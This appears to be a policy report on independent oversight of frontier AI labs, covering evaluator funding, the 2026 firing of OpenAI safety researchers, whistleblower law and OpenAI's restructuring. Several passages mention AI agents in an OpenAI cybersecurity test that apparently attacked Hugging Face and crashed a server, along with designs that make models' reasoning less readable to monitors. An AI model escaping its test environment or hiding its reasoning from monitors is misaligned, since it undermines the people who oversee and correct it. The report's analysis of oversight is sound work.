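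Investors can also profit by selling the company, perhaps to a lab. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it, but an evaluator that might one day want such an offer has a reason not to offend the likely buyer. Anthropic joined Goodfire's funding round in April 2025, so Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, has had a rival lab as a shareholder.

METR has so far received too little government money to be under much pressure from it. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of its donors, and METR says that its contract to help the European AI Office with methods of assessing loss-of-control risks provides a small part of its income. An agency that pays for advice chooses the questions, and a new minister may end the work. The agency has less reason than a lab to want good news about a particular model, but a government that is trying to attract AI companies may still prefer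 not to hear that one of them is dangerous.

### Evidence that payment changes findings

Research on industry money in academic AI mostly shows how common it is. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, studied faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this with the tobacco industry's support for health research, but it did not show that the money had altered anyone's results. A company may also prefer to fund academics who already agree with it.

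Medicine has better data, because many similar drug trials have been run with and without company funding. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled research comparing the two and found that company-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. This correlation doesn't prove that funding causes bias, because companies may sponsor trials of the drugs most likely to work.

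Some AI researchers avoid industry funding without waiting for proof that it biases research. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021, a year after she left Google in a dispute over a research paper, to do research free of large technology companies' influence. It started with $3.7 million from foundations, enough to pay a small team of researchers but not to train or run frontier models on a large scale.

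The best causal evidence comes from an experiment at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have a licensed private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

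The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly placed 233 of 473 factories in two regions under a new system for two years, leaving the others under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting it choose, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technical staff later repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with these re-checks.

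Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Factories responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall relative to the normal spread of readings. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

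Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so their honesty depended on their incentives as well as their character. This weakens any defence of an AI evaluator that rests mainly on the integrity of its staff. Licensing had not kept the auditors honest either.

The Gujarat result applies only partly to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney. AI evaluators often have to judge whether a model might deceive its developers, and two careful, honest teams may disagree. A second team can rerun some tests if the lab keeps the same version of the model and grants access to it again. Random assignment would also be harder because there are only a few dozen evaluators and many are specialists. A biology lab, for example, would be a poor choice to test for deceptive reasoning.

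Gujarat's regulator could also penalise a factory after a bad report, so factories had reason to clean up when audits became honest. No regulator can penalise a lab for most findings about AI models, so a more truthful report might not change a lab's behaviour. The experiment changed how auditors were selected, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Random selection may matter most for AI, because an unpaid evaluator like METR has no fee to lose but still needs the lab to choose it again.

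### Could labs pay into a common fund?

A pooled fund would copy part of the Gujarat system. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The top companies' 2025 figures for this spending range from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. The smallest of these contributions would have covered all of METR's spending in 2024.

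An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and set standards for assessors' qualifications. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period, and would have a protected way to report interference. The plan includes internal checks on their work but, unlike the Gujarat experiment, no random re-tests by a second team. Re-tests would be worth the cost because they can expose careless assessors as well as dishonest ones.

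Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Forum has the money and the contacts, but if the labs help write the eligibility rules, they could exclude a difficult evaluator without any one company having to reject it. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the AI Safety Fund, so it is possible to separate the money from decisions about who receives it.

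Voluntary contributions are a bigger weakness. A company that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying, and the fund's managers would know it. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but only a government could impose one. The fund would also become the largest source of money for most evaluators, and a group it turned down might have no other source of funding. Philanthropy would therefore still be useful for work that the fund's managers considered unimportant or too hostile.

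Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom prefers that the government license verifiers. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large labs for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing can keep out incompetent firms and lets the state revoke a dishonest firm's licence. But if each lab still chose and paid its own verifier from the licensed firms, the system would resemble the one that failed in Gujarat.

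Koivula and Tlaie's most encouraging precedent is an industry that paid for its own inspectors. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association that grew into the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection bodies. The association both inspected and insured boilers, so a lenient inspection could cost it money if a boiler exploded. AI evaluators have no comparable stake in being right. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually charge companies less if they pass credible assessments, but they accept that AI's largest risks may be too widespread to insure in the usual way and would need strong liability laws.

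Pooled funding would not give evaluators access to unreleased models either. A lab could pay its full share, accept the assigned assessor and then offer only a week with a finished product. Contributors would also have to promise a minimum level of access and let the fund say publicly when they failed to provide it. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding as a long-term aim, but in 2026 it chose both METR and Accenture itself.

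## What happens to lab employees who work with outsiders or speak out?

Even an evaluator with its own funding and a signed contract needs to know what to ask a lab for. Lab employees can help because they know which records exist, which questions are worth asking and which of the company's public claims are incomplete. Some have lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, though it is usually hard to establish whether that was why.

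### What employees know and what they risk

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter from twenty House Democrats that cites the New York Times. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter's lead author, Greg Casar of Texas, had written to OpenAI before, and that the company's reply of 31 August did not mention these warnings. Outsiders relying on that reply would not have known to ask about them.

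Employees also have some power over their employer. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that labs fear their staff will decide the company is in the wrong, because the company would then struggle to keep and hire the people it needs.

Employees have a lot to lose by speaking out or working with outsiders. Confidentiality agreements expose them to lawsuits, and much of their wealth may be in company shares that they can't freely sell. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a researcher with a reputation for leaking may struggle to find similar work.

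### Earlier cases

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she founded an independent institute, where she could publish without a company's approval but no longer had an insider's view of Google.

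OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in 2024, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned), according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI withdrew the terms that May for current and former employees. It said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

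The dispute continued after the withdrawal. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements could penalise employees who took concerns to the government. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to do so. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024) reports that the staff of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had asked for the agreements but had not yet received them.

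In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* lists what they wanted from AI companies: an end to non-disparagement agreements, an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, a culture that allowed open criticism, and no retaliation against staff who went public after those channels had failed.

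The closest precedent for the 2026 dismissals, though it received less attention, came in April 2024, when OpenAI reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believed the real reason was that he had raised security concerns with the board. But OpenAI did at least tell him explicitly which action he was fired for, according to thezvi.

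### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI and knew the outside groups well. Korbak studied how to monitor models' chains of thought and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment at OpenAI. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A 2025 position paper by the three and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable.

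That aim became contentious in the summer of 2026, when people at several labs were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

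Meanwhile, Korbak was arguing inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access for its investigation. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt, one of the investigators, through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, on 1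 October, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

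Wang's case had less to do with outsiders. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for work, and says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and says she reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

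On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve its ability to monitor frontier models, and to keep letting its safety researchers talk openly with outside researchers. They also denied being The Information's source and said they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

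OpenAI answered the next day that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company said that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the firings. According to an internal memo, OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

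### What remains unproven

OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. No one has shown that OpenAI fired them for their views. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. He has since joined METR, which declined to comment on the firings.

The loss of the deleted messages makes it harder for OpenAI to prove that Korbak leaked anything, and for him to prove that he didn't. He called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and plenty of people do use them for security.

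The timing looks bad for OpenAI. In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two other advocates for whistleblowers point out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord. They see a contradiction between promising to share information with evaluators and firing people for allegedly doing so. OpenAI could reasonably reply that sharing records under a contract is different from an employee sharing them privately. Even Anthropic excludes model architectures, the subject of the suspected leak at OpenAI, from what its staff should share with METR. If one of the three fired employees did pass on architectural secrets, few labs would have kept that person.

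But that defence depends on facts OpenAI has not disclosed, and thezvi acknowledges that it may have legal and ethical reasons not to. OpenAI could still have given the three a private written explanation, but they say they never received one. Balesni first called the firings pretextual, and later said that part of him wished they had resulted from "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

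The firings, whatever their motive, may discourage other employees from talking. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to speak to third parties, and Wang worried that staff would not tell auditors "what's really going on". This evidence is second-hand and comes from people with a grievance, but employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so in public.

Casar and his colleagues wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

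### Why OpenAI accepted "Pacing the Frontier"

Two months before the firings, OpenAI had endorsed a public letter that hundreds of its employees signed. "Pacing the Frontier", released in late July 2026, warned that AI could soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. More than 1,100 employees of frontier labs had signed it shortly after its launch, and Anthropic also endorsed it.

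thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count for the evening of 28 July that compares signatures with LinkedIn's staff numbers.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough estimates because LinkedIn's numbers depend on who has a profile and how they list their employer. But the signatories also included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, so junior staff who signed had little reason to fear for their jobs.

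The letter was also easy for a company to accept. It asked the government for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, and any slowdown that followed would apply to competitors too. The letter didn't criticise any employer or disclose any secrets. OpenAI also could not have fired 350 people over it without badly damaging itself.

OpenAI put up with much harsher opinions from individuals too. While he worked there, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts support the company's claim that it does not fire people for speaking out, although it dismissed both men soon afterwards.

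The most likely distinction is between opinions and information. OpenAI let employees say publicly that AI was dangerous, but investigated them when it suspected that details of a model had leaked. This is ordinary commercial behaviour, and Wang, who signed the letter and coined its use of "pacing", kept her job when it appeared. Evaluators need the information more than the opinions. A thousand signatures can influence politicians, but they don't help METR decide which monitoring records to request.

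### Would whistleblower law protect an employee who talks to an evaluator?

US law probably doesn't protect lab employees who speak out about conduct that is dangerous but legal. The country has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Federal law protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects lab employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger that results from a "catastrophic risk". Sayidali and colleagues argue that the threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, is too high. The law protects only reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the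 employee's managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Outside evaluators and journalists are not on the list.

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold by covering reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). But as introduced, it protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company, so an employee who went only to an outside evaluator would again have no clear protection.

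Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

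Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realised in June 2026 that a model could escape its test environment and attack another company. Under SB 53 she could have told the attorney general, but OpenAI might have argued that the danger fell well short of a catastrophe. Grassley's bill would have given her a stronger case. Neither SB 53 nor the bill would have protected her if she had told METR instead, so she would have had to rely on OpenAI's goodwill.

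These laws also fit the three researchers awkwardly because a whistleblower normally admits to disclosing something and claims the right to do so, while they say they disclosed nothing confidential. Their better argument might be that OpenAI punished them for warnings they gave inside the company, since both SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect some internal reports. They would have to show that those warnings described a serious enough danger and contributed to the firings, and OpenAI would point to its leak investigation.

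Labs could close the gap themselves by promising not to punish staff for giving safety information to an approved evaluator. In his letter, Casar asks Altman to promise more broadly not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo states that staff on the approved list may talk, but gives everyone else no way to raise a concern in confidence.

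## What happened when nonprofits opposed OpenAI's restructuring?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could block OpenAI's restructuring, so small nonprofits could put pressure on the company through them without its consent. By contrast, OpenAI can turn away an evaluator or dismiss an employee who talks to one.

### The plan and the two attorneys general

In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit set up a for-profit arm under its control, with a cap on investors' profits. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund work in areas such as health care and education. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* describes the plan as an attempt to reassure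 investors, who reportedly disliked nonprofit control after the board briefly fired Sam Altman in November 2023.

Because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware, that state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the charity's intended beneficiaries, "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that do business or hold assets in his state. Under the plan, both would have lost most of their authority over OpenAI's business. As a speaker on Lawfare explained, attorneys general can't sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Only shareholders can, and they have little reason to sue when the company favours them over its mission.

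### What the campaigners asked for

In April 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) published an open letter urging Jennings and Bonta to stop the plan and so preserve their own power to protect the public. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, organised the campaign with staff from Encode and from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a small legal nonprofit. Fortune counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees and Geoffrey Hinton.

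The letter listed six safeguards to keep. OpenAI's mission would come before profit, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. Investors' profits would stay capped, with the surplus going to the nonprofit. A majority of the board would be independent. The nonprofit would own any artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Finally, OpenAI would keep its charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

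OpenAI's main defence was that it needed ordinary shares to compete for investors and staff. The letter replied that competing helps the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI reaching AGI before its rivals, and that OpenAI was giving up the main thing that set it apart from them. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how OpenAI could have stayed at the frontier if investors had refused to fund it. A nonprofit in full control of a company that had fallen behind would have little influence over how anyone built AGI.

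On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. A week later, in a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean little. Even if the nonprofit could replace company directors who put profit ahead of safety, the new directors would have the same legal duty to balance the mission against shareholders' interests and might make the same choice. The letter therefore asked for a primary duty to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. It also asked for a nonprofit board with the power to fire directors and executives, or an equally strong means of enforcement.

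A coalition of California nonprofits called Eyes on OpenAI was more concerned with the charity's assets. It grew to more than 60 organisations, including civil-rights groups, labour advocates and foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The coalition wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to have the kind of independence California required in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers could become for-profit companies only after placing their charitable assets in foundations with separate boards. OpenAI's nonprofit could have this independence and still control the company, as Not For Private Gain demanded, but only if it had its own directors.

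The Midas Project mainly supplied evidence. Its website, The OpenAI Files, has a section on conflicts of interest involving the chief executive and the board. Not For Private Gain later cited that section when it questioned whether some directors were really independent.

### What they got

Both attorneys general agreed in late October 2025 not to object to the restructuring, after OpenAI had accepted 20 conditions. The table compares the demands with those conditions and the company's new legal documents.

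| Demand | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mission before profit | Only in safety and security decisions |
| A duty that attorneys general can enforce | They can enforce the conditions and the nonprofit directors' duties, but not a duty to the mission in ordinary business decisions |
| Capped profits for investors | No cap; the nonprofit gets 26% of the company and a right to more shares |
| Nonprofit ownership of AGI | Refused |
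| Stopping to help a safer project | The company adopts the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation |
| A majority-independent board | Granted, but the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| Power to fire directors and executives | The nonprofit appoints directors and can remove them; nothing on executives |
| Staff and information for the nonprofit's board | The company must provide reasonable resources free of charge |
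| Independent governance of charitable assets | Nearly all directors sit on both boards; a second nonprofit-only director is due within a year |

The most important gain concerns safety. Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes and halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The agreement protected these powers, which the committee already had. The separate contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public, nor is the 2024 board resolution that sets out its authority.

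The nonprofit's control over the company's directors has limits too. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's powers last only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board could give up those shares.

The campaign lost most clearly on money. The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, compared with the $30 billion reported in January 2025. But under the old structure it would have received all profits above the caps, and nobody outside OpenAI can value what it lost because the company has not fully disclosed the caps. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that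 this incentive gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when its safety committee decides whether to release a model. The statement calls the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

### Who deserves the credit?

The attorneys general were decisive in changing OpenAI's plan. Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, six months before Not For Private Gain's first letter, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed its plan in May after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Her office has an interest in claiming credit, but Not For Private Gain also describes most of the improvements as requirements of the attorneys general.

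The campaign's influence is harder to establish. In its May letter, it asked for a duty to the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, and the October version included one, limited to safety and security. But Jennings says she had focused on the mission and on nonprofit control from the start, so she might have insisted on the duty anyway. The letters probably helped by giving two state offices detailed legal arguments and showing them that prominent economists and law professors would support a tough position. Neither office has publicly attributed a particular condition to the campaign.

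OpenAI took its opponents seriously enough to answer them. In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) argued that many of the legal claims in a petition against the restructuring "collapse under a fair account of the facts". It added that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was already pressing some of the same claims in court.

Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission. A verdict can't have forced the October terms, because the case was still weeks from trial in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). Musk may have had more effect as a would-be buyer. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by him. So two months before the campaign's first letter, OpenAI already had its own reason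 to leave the nonprofit with some control.

Investors wanted a simpler structure with fewer limits on their returns, and they largely got it. The restructuring removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI. Not For Private Gain concedes that this claim would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of going public. The campaigners did best on safety, where the attorneys general already agreed with them and the immediate cost to investors was lower.

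### The subpoenas

While the attorneys general were reviewing the plan, OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from its critics. It had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits by October 2025, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that they included the San Francisco Foundation, Encode, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Midas Project also received subpoenas.

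*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. A sheriff's officer delivered them to his home. OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. Calvin says it also wanted his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, then a bill that Encode was backing. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, says OpenAI demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups. Johnston wrote that he would have answered "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

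OpenAI said it was looking for hidden backers. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, noted that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case, and said a subpoena about its involvement and funding was "a routine step in litigation". The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, who said the company wanted to know whether the groups' funders held shares in its competitors. A company in a lawsuit with a very rich rival may reasonably want to know whether he is paying for public attacks on it, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. Ray Seilie, a litigator not involved in the dispute, told NBC News that the request to Calvin could have been even more demanding.

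Kwon's explanation is less convincing for the Midas Project, which had criticised the restructuring but is not known to have filed anything in Musk's case. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's communications about SB 53. The groups denied any ties to Musk, and some of OpenAI's evidence of ties was weak. OpenAI suspected that Musk was connected to CANI, another critic, because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The couple who owned the house said they had named the company after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

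The groups described the subpoenas as intimidation. Answering them took time and led to legal fees, and *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports a complaint that insurers had refused cover. Losing insurance could do a small nonprofit more lasting damage than a single legal bill, because any later lawsuit might bankrupt it. Nonprofit leaders also told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the suggestion of links to Musk could hurt their credibility. These accounts come from the recipients, and none proves that OpenAI intended to silence anyone. Several groups kept criticising OpenAI, some more prominently than before.

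Some criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but argued that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes Steven Adler, a former employee, who suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what its lawyers were doing.

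It is unclear how the requests ended. In January 2026 the Chronicle of Philanthropy still described the subpoenas as part of ongoing litigation. It reported no court ruling on them and no evidence that Musk had funded the groups. The attorneys general had already made their decision by then, and the subpoenas had not stopped the campaigners from being heard before it.

### Did the safety committee use its powers?

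The safety committee has used its powers to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody at OpenAI had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this in its September assessment of the restructuring, but notes that OpenAI has not said when the delays happened or why.

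The committee's role in the Hugging Face attack is much less clear. On 27 June 2026, more than a week before the attack, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later, without using its monitors of the models' reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

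The committee may have known and done nothing, but it may also not have heard. Its formal powers are widest over releases, and these agents were running in internal tests. The agreement with California covers safety practices in "model development", so the committee could have asked about the tests, but part-time directors can't keep track of thousands of employees' work without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A lack of staff matters more now that the committee is also due to receive Transluce's full findings.

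Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated five as met, presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, and listed three as possible breaches: putting the mission first on safety, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, both of which OpenAI had subpoenaed, wrote the assessment, but they rely heavily on court testimony and OpenAI's own reports and do not allege a definite breach.

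They could not go much further, because the documents that would settle the question belong to OpenAI. The attorneys general are better placed, since senior company staff must be available to meet them every quarter and a San Francisco court can resolve disputes over California's agreement. California has also sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but had not done so by September. The two directors it added in July sat on both boards and ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

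## Do protests and public campaigns change decisions?

Unlike the opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, most campaigners against AI labs can't appeal to an official with the power to block a company's plans. They try to persuade the public, legislators or the labs' own leaders. The labs are free to ignore these campaigns and usually do, but a 2025 campaign over one of Google's models got the company to answer a question it had avoided for months.

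### Open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no lab stopped. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter made headlines without affecting the industry's pace. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

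In October 2025, the institute changed its demand and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. More than 700 people signed on the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total soon passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton; Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. No frontier lab has accepted the ban.

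The institute published a poll of Americans with the statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inferred from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show this, because people who don't support unregulated development may still want their country to develop superintelligence first, or may have no opinion. The 64% figure is a fairer measure and still a clear majority, though it comes from an organisation that campaigns for the ban.

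Labs have been more willing to endorse letters that ask nothing of them immediately, such as "Pacing the Frontier".

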